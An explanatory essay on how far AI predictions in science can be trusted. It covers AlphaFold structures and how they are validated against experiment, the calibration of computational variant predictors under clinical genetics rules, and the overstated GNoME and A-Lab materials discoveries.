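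Checking even a small share of these predictions by experiment would be very expensive. Between 2000 and 2017, the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme, tried to solve protein structures on a near-industrial scale. Mohnen and Gans (2026) report in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins reached the PDB, at a cost of $66,000 to $138,000 per deposited structure. At the lower figure, solving structures for 1% of the AlphaFold Database would cost about $140 billion.

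### Keeping the two kinds of structure apart

Since October 2006 the PDB has accepted only structures based substantially on measurements of a physical sample. Researchers can deposit purely computed models in ModelArchive, which the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics runs, and AlphaFold's predictions have their own database. Computed models also have their own file standard, ModelCIF, with fields for how the model was made and the estimated confidence in each part.

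Since 2022 the RCSB PDB website has shown computed models alongside experimental structures, under different labels, and users can choose whether to include them in a search. The labels and the colouring by confidence help only on the website. In the older PDB file format, each atom has a number called the B-factor, which is higher when the atom's position is more blurred. AlphaFold's files use the same column for pLDDT, a score that is higher when the prediction is more confident. A program that mistook an AlphaFold file for an experimental structure would therefore treat the most confidently predicted regions as the most blurred.

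Crystallographers' software now applies AlphaFold's confidence scores automatically, so many crystallographers act on the scores without reading them. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, reports that both major software suites convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor when they import a prediction, and remove the low-confidence regions. Other tools use the predicted aligned error to split a prediction into domains.

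Journals have required authors to deposit experimental structures since the 1990s, but they have no equally uniform rule for papers that rest on a prediction. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which hosts the AlphaFold Database, asks users to cite three papers about the database. Hill and Stein looked for these citations in the protein literature that curators link to SwissProt, a catalogue of about 570,000 well-studied proteins. In 2024 only about 2% of the papers cited any of the three, which Hill and Stein think may reflect poor compliance. If they are right, readers often cannot tell that a conclusion depends on a prediction. Even with a proper citation, a referee would not know what confidence AlphaFold assigned to the loop or pocket on which the argument depends.

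### Whether laboratories have stopped measuring

Predictions do not appear to be replacing experiments. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited in the PDB between 2017 and early 2024, after excluding molecules other than proteins, proteins from the Covid-19 virus and batches of near-identical structures. Laboratories deposited structures at the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before it, or perhaps slightly faster. By the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

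Experimenters kept studying the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. The average pLDDT of the proteins they studied fell by only about one point, compared with a standard deviation of more than ten. However, Hill and Stein mention another study, by Qian, that found researchers did move away from proteins with an average pLDDT above 90 when comparing proteins within narrow classes.

The steady output does not prove that all these experiments were worth doing. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists have spent years learning to solve structures and may prefer to keep doing it. The continued interest of leading journals is some evidence that the work is still worthwhile, although referees are often structural biologists too.

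Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab, writing in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than other structural biologists with similar earlier records. This widely reported figure compares groups of researchers, so it does not mean that the world's output rose by nearly half. To identify researchers linked to AlphaFold, the study started with three core AlphaFold papers and traced the papers that cite them, then the papers that cite those. Researchers who took up other recent advances in the field also submitted more structures than the baseline group, but the difference was smaller.

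Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish that AlphaFold caused the difference. A well-funded laboratory may be quicker to adopt new tools and would have solved more structures anyway. Citation counts also overstate use, because researchers cite many papers without using their methods. Google DeepMind supported the study financially, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report.

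The 45 to 49% figure is compatible with flat total output. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of structures deposited in 2024 were associated with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold led the researchers behind those structures to deposit 47% more, then without it they would have deposited about 14 structures instead of 20.5 out of every 100, so total output would have risen by only about 7%. A change of that size would be hard to see in quarterly counts, which vary anyway. If productive laboratories were simply more likely to use AlphaFold, the total would not have changed at all.

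The total number of deposits can also stay steady while the predictions being tested change. Mohnen and Gans linked about 530,000 proteins to their PDB entries and compared those that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it does not. They estimate that AlphaFold raised deposits by 41% for a protein predicted confidently from end to end. All the growth came from further structures of proteins already in the archive, often in a new shape or bound to another molecule, which AlphaFold 2 does not show. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and their structures tended to be closer to known ones.

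Sun and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that the share of structures from unfamiliar proteins stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. The share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above that trend. This estimate assumes that the decline would have continued at the same pace without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans instead assume that, after adjusting for other differences, deposits of well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins would have kept changing in parallel. Nobody can test either assumption directly, so it is not yet clear whether AlphaFold has drawn experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them.

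The first experimental structure from an unfamiliar protein family tests AlphaFold where its errors are hardest to foresee, while another structure of a well-known protein mostly tests it where it had plenty of training data. Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have too little incentive to solve structures from unfamiliar families, because much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next prediction system.

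### Who skips the experiment

A later version of Hill and Stein's paper includes a survey of structural biologists on whether they trusted AlphaFold2 or other structure predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Some 29% said they never did, 42% said they usually did not, and 6% said they did always or most of the time, which leaves about 23% in between. These figures come from the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's newsletter *What Was AlphaFold?*, which quotes the survey but does not give the number of respondents, so their precision is unclear.

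The question was about skipping the experiment, so it measured reliance on AlphaFold. The newsletter misreads the result as showing that only 6% of structural biologists usually trust AlphaFold's findings. A structural biologist who trusts a prediction may still run the experiment to see the protein with a drug bound to it, or because solving structures is her job. Structural biologists also have an interest in showing that their experiments are still needed. In an email to colleagues titled *The experiment is still very much needed (though AlphaFold helps a lot)*, Terwilliger (2023) recommended his team's careful comparison of predictions with density maps as an article that would help them make this case.

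Biologists in other fields, most of whom have never solved a structure, are the most likely to skip the experiment. Hill and Stein studied papers about what proteins do, excluding those that report structures. After July 2021, papers about proteins with no experimental structure increased by 16 to 25% relative to papers about proteins with one, and by 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. So research is growing fastest on proteins for which the prediction may be the only structure available.

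Biologists who use a prediction may still test it experimentally. Andrea Pauli's laboratory wanted to know how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm, and had found an essential protein on the egg's surface called Bouncer. AlphaFold's prediction for an obscure sperm protein, Tmem81, helped the group hypothesise that three sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported this. Another group studied midnolin, which helps cells destroy other proteins. AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a short strand of the target protein. When the researchers mutated or deleted that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound to them.

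Experiments like these are usually much easier than solving a structure. They check the part of the prediction that the argument depends on but leave most of the atomic positions unchecked. The midnolin result is good evidence for where the two proteins touch, but a chemist designing a drug for that site would need more.

Researchers can also use cross-linking to run rough checks on many proteins at once. They treat living cells with a chemical that ties together nearby amino acids, then break up the proteins and identify the tied pairs. If a predicted structure puts a tied pair too far apart for the chemical to reach, either the prediction has an error or the protein takes another shape in the cell. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a study of human cells that tested high-confidence predictions for proteins with no experimental structure. The predictions were consistent with 92% of the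 cross-links within a single chain, compared with 89 to 99% for structures in the PDB.

This evidence is particularly useful because it covers proteins whose structures nobody had solved. Cross-linking misses proteins that are too scarce in the cell to detect, and it would not reveal a predicted side chain that points the wrong way.

### Using a prediction to solve the structure that will test it

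An experimental structure can verify a prediction only if it was determined without that prediction. But crystallographers now often use AlphaFold predictions to solve structures, through a technique called molecular replacement.

Molecular replacement supplies the phases that an X-ray detector cannot record. The crystallographer starts with a model she expects to resemble her protein. A program rotates and shifts the model inside the crystal's repeating unit until the amplitudes calculated from it match the measured ones as closely as possible. The program then calculates phases from the positioned model and combines them with the measured amplitudes to produce a density map. The crystallographer corrects the model where it disagrees with the map, calculates a better map and repeats. The method typically works if the starting model is within about 1.5 Å of the true structure on average.

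Before AlphaFold, the starting model for molecular replacement was nearly always an experimental structure of a related protein, so the method was difficult when no known structure shared at least about 30% of the new protein's sequence. AlphaFold's predictions have largely removed this obstacle. Terwilliger's group tried them on the same 215 crystal structures it later used to test pLDDT. The original crystallographers had determined the phases by experiment, which suggests that molecular replacement had not worked. With AlphaFold's predictions as starting models, it succeeded for 208 of the 215. Automated refinement then produced a good model for 87% of the structures, meaning that at least half of the central carbon atoms were within 2 Å of their deposited positions.

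Successfully using a prediction to interpret a crystal's diffraction data partly verifies the prediction. The amplitudes are measured from the crystal, and a prediction with the wrong overall shape would usually fail to fit them and give an unreadable map. But this checks the structure as a whole, and a prediction can fit the data well enough to succeed and still have mistakes in its details.

The details are at risk because the appearance of a density map depends more on phases than on amplitudes, so the map tends to resemble the starting model even where the crystal differs from it. Suppose AlphaFold misplaces a loop of ten amino acids in a protein of 300, and the real loop moves too much to give a clear signal. The first map may show faint density along the wrong path. If the crystallographer accepts that path, the PDB will contain an experimental structure with AlphaFold's loop in it,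 and anyone who later compares the two will count the loop as a correct prediction. A mistake in an experimental template carried over into the SARS-CoV-2 enzyme structures in much the same way.

Crystallographers still have protection against larger errors. AlphaFold does not affect the measured amplitudes, and refinement never uses the withheld reflections, so free R will stay high if much of the prediction is wrong and nobody corrects it. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold had worse free R values on average, but the difference vanished when they compared structures of the same resolution. This is probably because researchers use AlphaFold on proteins that give poorer crystals. The finding is good evidence that AlphaFold has not caused a general decline in quality. It is weak evidence about small inherited errors, because ten misplaced amino acids out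 of 300 would barely change a statistic calculated over the whole crystal.

Researchers can use the deposited data to check for small errors. Someone who suspects a loop can remove it from the model, refine the rest and recalculate the map. If density for the loop reappears, the evidence came from the crystal. Otherwise, the loop probably came from the starting model. Most loops will never get this test, because it takes someone who knows the method and has a reason to suspect the loop.

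The structures most exposed to this problem would also best test a prediction system. By early 2024, among crystal structures solved by molecular replacement whose entries name a starting model, more than half of those for proteins without a close known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the others. Crystallographers who can get phases from AlphaFold also have less reason to determine them experimentally. In 2022, Terwilliger's group found 215 recent structures with experimental phases, but someone repeating the test in ten years may find far fewer.

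Developers could try to test new systems only on structures solved without predictions, but they could not identify all of these from the PDB's records. The PDB encourages but does not require depositors to name their starting model, and Hill and Stein found that about 10% of the structures solved by molecular replacement named none. Making the entry compulsory would take depositors very little effort.

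Researchers who use electron cryomicroscopy cite AlphaFold nearly twice as often as crystallographers do. Microscope images retain the phase information, so the prediction does not shape the map the way it does in crystallography. But some maps are too coarse to show atoms. Researchers built most of the nuclear pore complex, a huge gateway into the cell's nucleus, by fitting AlphaFold models into maps with a resolution of 12 to 23 Å. Such a map can confirm that a domain is in the right place, but the atomic detail comes from AlphaFold and so can't serve as ground truth for testing it.

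Predictions can also reveal mistakes in experiments, as some did at CASP. In one structure from electron cryomicroscopy, the researchers had apparently followed the chain correctly but assigned amino acids to the wrong positions along it. A model rebuilt using AlphaFold's prediction fitted the experimental map well. In a larger comparison, Fowler and Williamson took 904 human proteins whose structures had been solved by nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution, and scored both AlphaFold's predictions and the deposited structures against the underlying measurements. AlphaFold's model was significantly better in 30% of cases and the deposited structure in 2%. If Fowler and Williamson had treated the deposited structures as ground truth, they would have counted many of AlphaFold's improvements as errors.

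### After the AlphaFold team

In summer 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team that built AlphaFold. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that other members had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, many of them more than a year earlier. The public database and the prediction server stayed online.

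EMBL-EBI still maintains the database. According to its *AlphaFold Database release notes*, it changed the interface that other programs use to fetch predictions, mainly because the collection was growing. It ran the old and new versions side by side for nine months, until June 2026, to give users time to adapt.

A database of predictions also needs updating because the protein sequences it is based on change. When curators correct a sequence, the old prediction describes a molecule that may not exist, and its confidence scores don't reflect the correction. AlphaSync, a resource at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, recalculates structures to keep up with UniProt, the main catalogue of protein sequences. For one 2026 release, AlphaSync's *Download updated protein structures* lists 70,883 updated structures covering 41,567 proteins.

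It is less clear who will maintain the prediction systems. Researchers outside DeepMind have reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold's work, and Biohub made ESMFold2 fully open source, so other laboratories can run it on newly solved proteins and see where it fails. Isomorphic Labs announced a new model in 2026 with substantial gains on interacting proteins, but kept it proprietary. Outside scientists cannot compare that model's confidence scores with their own new structures unless the company gives them access or enters the model in a blind test such as CASP.

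## How clinical genetics limits the weight of a computer prediction

Structural biologists mostly decide for themselves how far to rely on a prediction, but clinical geneticists follow written rules because doctors may act on their conclusions straight away. The rules give each kind of evidence a weight, and for years they gave computer predictions the smallest weight available.

Suppose a woman with a family history of breast cancer takes a genetic test, and the laboratory finds a rare missense variant in a gene linked to the disease. A missense variant is a DNA change that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another, and many are harmless. The laboratory has to classify the variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. If it chooses pathogenic, her doctors will probably change her treatment or screening, and may stop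 the extra screening of relatives who don't carry the variant. An experiment on the altered protein could help the laboratory decide, but usually nobody has done one.

A computer can predict in seconds whether a genetic variant is likely to cause disease. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) put the number of prediction programs at over 400 in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. SIFT, one of the oldest, checks whether related proteins tolerate changes at the same position. REVEL combines the scores of several other programs. Google DeepMind developed AlphaMissense from AlphaFold and trained it partly on variants found in the general population, treating those variants as harmless. REVEL and AlphaMissense both give a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for variants more likely to cause disease.

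### The 2015 rules

Most laboratories follow rules from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) lists the kinds of evidence a laboratory may use and rates each as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. For example, finding a variant in a sick child but in neither healthy parent is strong evidence, and the variant's absence from databases of the general population is moderate evidence. A variant is classified as likely pathogenic if it has one strong and one moderate item of evidence, or three moderate items. The working group defined "likely" as more than 90% certain, a figure it called arbitrary.

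Richards and colleagues counted computer predictions only as supporting evidence and advised against classifying a variant on predictions alone. Predictions that pointed towards disease were coded PP3, and those that pointed away from it were coded BP4. Programs at the time were 65 to 80% accurate on known disease variants, and most labelled too many variants as harmful. A laboratory could use either code only if its programs agreed. It could count the code only once, however many programs it ran, because the programs relied on much the same information.

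Most participants at a 2013 workshop wanted a points system. The working group rejected the idea because it thought points would imply a more exact understanding of the evidence than geneticists had.

### From strengths to odds

The rules turned out to be close to a points system anyway. Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, showed that they nearly match Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, although the committee had not considered it. In terms of odds, the formula is:

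posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the variant is pathogenic before the laboratory considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones.

Tavtigian and colleagues used a prior probability of 10%, which suits a test that finds about ten variants in relevant genes, one of which causes the disease. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the laboratory has one piece of strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 18.7, the posterior odds are 0.111 × 18.7, or 2.08. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 2.08 / 3.08, or about 68%. This is well short of the 90% needed for "likely pathogenic".

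The other likelihood ratios were 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 350 for very strong. Each level's ratio is the square of the ratio one level below, because the 2015 rules repeatedly let two items of one strength replace one item of the next. A single supporting item raises the probability only from 10% to 19%. One strong and one moderate item together have a ratio of 81, which gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Of the 18 combinations in the rules, 16 fitted the scheme. One exception was a pair of strong items, which the rules classed as pathogenic although the pair gives a probability of 97.5%, below the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues required for that class.

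Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker then converted the strengths into points in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*. Supporting evidence counts for 1 point, moderate for 2, strong for 4 and very strong for 8, and the points are negative for evidence that a variant is benign. Each point multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic by about 2.08. In a talk on the system, Laner (2026) says a variant is likely pathogenic at 6 to 9 points and pathogenic at 10 or more.

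A computer prediction can decide a variant's classification even when it adds only one point. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* (2026) classifies variants in a gene linked to childhood glaucoma. The variant p.Ala237Glu got 4 points because patients also had a pathogenic variant on the other copy of the gene, 1 for being rare and 1 for the prediction. The total of 6 made it likely pathogenic. Without the prediction, it would have had 5 points, about an 81% probability of being pathogenic, and its classification would have stayed uncertain.

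The probability that a variant causes disease also depends on the prior probability. If a laboratory found a variant by chance in a gene unrelated to the patient's symptoms, the prior might be 1%, and the same strong evidence would raise it only to about 16%. Richards and colleagues wrote their rules for patients with a suspected inherited disorder and urged further caution with healthy people.

### How much a score is worth

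With a numerical scale, geneticists could ask how much weight a particular score deserved. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) did this for 13 predictors in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, working with the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that refines the 2015 rules.

They took their known answers from ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories post their classifications of variants. From the December 2019 version, they kept rare missense variants labelled pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. They dropped variants with conflicting labels and any they could identify as developers' training data. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

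ClinVar contains a larger share of pathogenic variants than the population does, so the team estimated the prior separately, using rare variants in gnomAD, a large population database, and got 4.41%. With a prior below 10%, evidence has to be stronger to reach the same final certainty, so the team raised the required likelihood ratios to 2.41 for supporting evidence, 5.79 for moderate and 33.5 for strong.

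For each predictor, the team then moved a narrow window along the range of scores. Each window had to contain at least 100 ClinVar variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants. If a window around 0.80 contains 6% of all the pathogenic variants and 1% of all the benign ones, for example, its likelihood ratio is 6, just enough for moderate evidence. To allow for chance, the team recalculated each ratio on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a cautious lower estimate. It set each threshold at the lowest score that qualified along with every score above it.

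The narrow window matters because an average over all scores above a cut-off can hide weak evidence near the cut-off. CADD, a widely used predictor, had a recommended cut-off of 20 for harmful variants. Pejaver and colleagues found that a benign variant was about six times as likely as a pathogenic one to score close to 20, so a score in that range was moderate evidence that a variant was harmless. At this cut-off, CADD also labelled 65% of the gnomAD variants as harmful, although only about 4% were likely to be pathogenic.

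Bergquist and colleagues applied the same method and data to newer predictors, including AlphaMissense, and added a three-point level between moderate and strong. Their thresholds for REVEL and AlphaMissense were:

| Evidence | Points | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, pathogenic | +4 | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |
| Between moderate and strong | +3 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.972 to 0.989 |
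| Moderate, pathogenic | +2 | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.906 to 0.971 |
| Supporting, pathogenic | +1 | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 |
| None | 0 | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 |
| Supporting, benign | −1 | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 |
| Moderate, benign | −2 | 0.053 to 0.183 | 0.071 to 0.099 |
| Between moderate and strong | −3 | 0.017 to 0.052 | 0.070 or less |
| Strong, benign | −4 | 0.016 or less | Not reached |

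AlphaMissense's developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores at least 0.564, but a score of 0.564 counts as no evidence either way on this scale. Bergquist and colleagues object to the label because in a clinic it means that several kinds of evidence together put the probability that the variant is pathogenic at 90% or more. They found that the new predictors were at best modestly better than the four ClinGen had already recommended, which include REVEL.

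The thresholds did well on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar in the following year. Every predictor that had reached the strong level for pathogenic variants met the required ratio again, and only PhyloP fell slightly short at the moderate level. When Bergquist and colleagues added a three-point level, some of the older predictors did not meet its standard.

ClinGen let predictions contribute up to 4 points towards classifying a variant as pathogenic. Some geneticists feared that laboratories would see too many strong scores. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one variant with a strong score per person, with a range of 0 to 4. That is few enough for a laboratory to follow up. The laboratory has to find other evidence before it can call a variant likely pathogenic,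 because a strong score leaves the variant 2 points short.

ClinGen also tells laboratories to use one predictor and to choose it before seeing any scores. Otherwise they could run several and keep the most striking result, and predictors disagree often enough for this to matter. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* reports that AlphaMissense rated 12% of 3,550 variants benign and 8% ambiguous, although all of them already had computer evidence of harm under the ACMG rules.

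### Labels that depend on earlier predictions

A ClinVar label records a laboratory's judgement, and under the 2015 rules that judgement could include a computer prediction. A predictor may therefore agree with ClinVar partly because laboratories used it, or a similar program, when choosing the label. Excluding the predictor's training variants from the test does not solve this problem.

A few such labels can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 pathogenic and 1,000 benign variants, and 300 of the pathogenic ones and 30 of the benign ones get a high score. The true likelihood ratio for a high score is 10. Now suppose laboratories label 10 of those 30 benign variants as pathogenic because of their high scores. In the database, 310 of 1,010 "pathogenic" variants and 20 of 990 "benign" ones now have high scores, so the ratio appears to be about 15. Mislabeling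 10 of the 2,000 variants has raised the apparent ratio by about half.

Leaving out uncertain variants may add to the error. If a disease-causing variant has a low score, that score counts as evidence that it doesn't cause disease, so the variant is more likely to remain uncertain and be left out of the data. The predictor would then look more accurate than it is.

The old rules limited this problem because a prediction worth 1 point could change a label only when the other evidence had brought the variant close to a boundary. Now that a prediction can be worth 4 points, new labels will depend more on predictors, and repeating the calibration with those labels will make the predictors look more accurate. Bergquist and colleagues largely avoided this by reusing the 2019 and 2020 labels, but other developers have used newer ones. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional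 evidence* calibrates a new predictor on the January 2025 version of ClinVar, in which some labels may already reflect the higher weights. Pejaver and colleagues asked laboratories to record in ClinVar the exact program, version and score they used, so that later researchers could leave out labels that depended on predictors.

Blind tests are a partial remedy. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) runs them for predictions about variants, as CASP does for protein structures. Pejaver and colleagues chose predictors partly for their consistent results in such assessments, and Bergquist and colleagues considered results from a CAGI challenge that covered missense variants across the genome. They argue that blind challenges are needed because developers know their methods and data so well that they can unintentionally influence their own tests.

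The usefulness of a blind test depends on where its answers come from. No predictor can have influenced unpublished laboratory measurements, although a variant that weakens a protein in a dish does not always make a person ill. Developers could not have trained on clinical labels that appear after the deadline, but the laboratories that assigned those labels may still have consulted a predictor. Even if CAGI's answers were perfect, ClinGen would need its separate calibration, because a ranking of predictors does not establish how many points a given score should receive.

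### Counting the same evidence twice

Laboratories can multiply likelihood ratios, or add points, only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent pieces of moderate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.33, have a combined ratio of 18.7, which raises a 10% prior to 68%. If the second piece repeats the first, the combined ratio is still 4.33 and the probability is about 32%.

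Computer predictions overlap with several other kinds of evidence. The 2015 rules give moderate weight to a variant's location in a critical part of a protein, such as the active site of an enzyme. Evolution tends to preserve those parts, and predictors use that preservation as a signal. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommended capping the combined weight of a prediction and this location evidence, coded PM1, at strong, or 4 points. They set no such cap on combining a prediction with evidence that a variant is rare, provided the predictor does not use frequency data directly.

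The cap prevents the largest errors but not smaller ones. Moderate evidence from a prediction and moderate evidence from the variant's location add up to exactly the 4 points the cap allows, so the total isn't reduced even if the two are largely the same evidence. The cap also applies only when predictions are combined with PM1. Pejaver and colleagues acknowledged that predictions overlap with PM5, the code for variants at a position where a different change is already known to cause disease, but they did not cap that combination.

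One of the glaucoma variants, p.Arg117Pro, has 6 points, the minimum for likely pathogenic. PM5 contributes 2 of them and the prediction contributes 1. If part of the prediction's point repeats evidence already counted under PM5, the true probability is somewhat below 90%. The difference is small for this variant, but such overlaps matter most for variants at a boundary, where they can change the classification reported to the patient. Researchers would need to measure how often the two kinds of evidence occur together in pathogenic and benign variants to replace the cap with a proper estimate.

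### One threshold for nearly two thousand genes

ClinGen's general thresholds come from data pooled across genes, so they may be wrong for a particular gene. Suppose a predictor gives high scores to 90% of both pathogenic and benign variants in gene A, but to 50% of pathogenic variants and 2% of benign ones in gene B. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 1 in gene A, which makes it uninformative, and 25 in gene B. If the database has 900 pathogenic and 100 benign variants from gene A, and 100 pathogenic and 900 benign variants from gene B, the pooled ratio is about 8. A laboratory that applied this figure to gene A would treat a high score as evidence that a variant is pathogenic, even though benign variants in that gene get high scores just as often.

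The best cut-offs for a particular gene can also differ from the general ones. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* tested AlphaMissense on a gene in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The best cut-offs were 0.65 or less for benign, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/7.5, and 0.75 or more for pathogenic, with a ratio of about 7. A BRCA1 variant with a score of 0.60 would therefore count as probably harmless, whereas the general thresholds would treat the score as no evidence. But each ratio is an average over all the variants beyond its cut-off, so a score of 0.60, which is close to the cut-off, may be weaker evidence than 1/7.5 suggests.

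Pejaver and colleagues endorse gene-specific thresholds where there are enough data, and ClinGen's expert panels can set them. But the data set Pejaver and colleagues used had an average of only about six variants per gene, and their method needs at least 100 in each window. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (2026) tries to get past this limit by calibrating predictors for protein domains as well as for genes. To see the effect on patients' results, the researchers took variants that expert panels had classified, replaced only the points from the prediction, and recalculated the class. Most disease genes have too few classified variants for their own thresholds, so laboratories will have to use some kind of pooled threshold for years.

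### The draft that would replace the rules

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists have drafted version 4.0 to replace the 2015 rules. It keeps the five classes but uses points throughout. The draft was still being tested in mid-2026, and a third round began on 14 July, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen warns that the draft's online calculator is not for clinical use.

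In an earlier trial, laboratories classified 30 variants from evidence that the organisers supplied. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* that for 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. One missense variant reached 8 points, enough to be classified as likely pathogenic, on what they call "predict data only". They do not define the term, which may include more than a program's score. If it means only the score, the draft standards would drop the principle that a prediction needs other evidence alongside it.

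Curators classified another variant as likely benign on prediction data worth a single point. All 26 classifications agreed, but 42% of these specialists said they disagreed with the result. Their unease is understandable, because a 10% prior makes a variant 90% likely to be benign before any evidence is considered, and one point raises this to about 95%. The 2015 rules require at least two supporting items for a likely benign classification. Under the draft, a laboratory might need only one modestly low score to tell a patient that her variant is probably harmless, and she and her doctors would then have little reason to look for more evidence.

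## What went wrong when AI-proposed materials were announced as discoveries

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. Materials scientists, unlike clinical geneticists, had not agreed on rules for how much a computer prediction could count. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) also reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, had used AI predictions to make 41 new materials. Chemists soon objected that many of the 41 were already known. The Berkeley team later corrected its paper to say the materials were new to its prediction system, but not necessarily to science.

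### How a computer judges a crystal nobody has made

A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other substances. Researchers first calculate the crystal's formation energy, which is its energy minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, usually given in electronvolts (eV) per atom. If the formation energy is negative, the crystal is more stable than its separate elements, but it may still be less stable than a mixture that includes other compounds of those elements.

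Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −1.00 eV per atom, and someone proposes a new compound, A₃B, with a formation energy of −0.45 eV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Two of the four atoms would then have a formation energy of −1.00 and two would have 0, for an average of −0.50. The mixture has the lower energy, so A₃B is unstable by 0.05 eV (50 meV) per atom.

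On a chart of formation energy against composition, straight lines joining the most stable compounds form a lower boundary called the convex hull. Each point on a line between two compounds represents a mixture of them. A₃B lies 50 meV above this boundary, a distance called its energy above the hull. Materials above the hull can still exist. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite but does not turn into graphite at any noticeable rate.

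If A₃B had a formation energy of −0.55 instead, it would be more stable than the mixture and would lie on the hull. But if someone then found another compound, A₂B, at −0.80, A₃B could split into A₂B and pure A, with an average of −0.60. A₃B would again be 50 meV above the hull, although nothing about it had changed.

Small errors in energy therefore matter. An error of 0.03 eV is small compared with a formation energy of −1.00 eV, but it is more than half of the margin that decided whether A₃B was stable. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, warn that models with good average accuracy can wrongly label many crystals as stable, because so many candidates lie close to the hull.

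The reference energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of how electrons behave in a material. When DFT confirms a neural network's prediction, this shows that the network can reproduce the calculation, but it provides no experimental evidence. The calculation can also be wrong. The A-Lab's paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes repeated attempts to make a lanthanum manganese oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, that produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but DFT puts it 120 meV per atom above the hull. If the calculation gave LaMnO₃ a realistic energy, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer count as stable.

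### GNoME's 381,000 candidates

GNoME produced more than a billion candidate crystals, largely by swapping elements in known ones. Neural networks estimated their energies and filtered out most of the candidates. Density functional theory (DFT) was then used to calculate the energies of the rest, and the results became training data for the next round. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that after six rounds DFT confirmed more than 80% of the structures the networks selected, up from less than 6% at the start.

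The 2.2 million crystals in the headline were stable compared with materials in earlier databases. Only 381,000 remained on the hull once they were also compared with one another. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that later finds could displace some of these, as GNoME's own had displaced at least 5,000 materials from earlier databases. When they recalculated crystals of two or three elements with a more accurate form of DFT, 84% were still stable, so about one in six lost that status through a change in the approximation alone.

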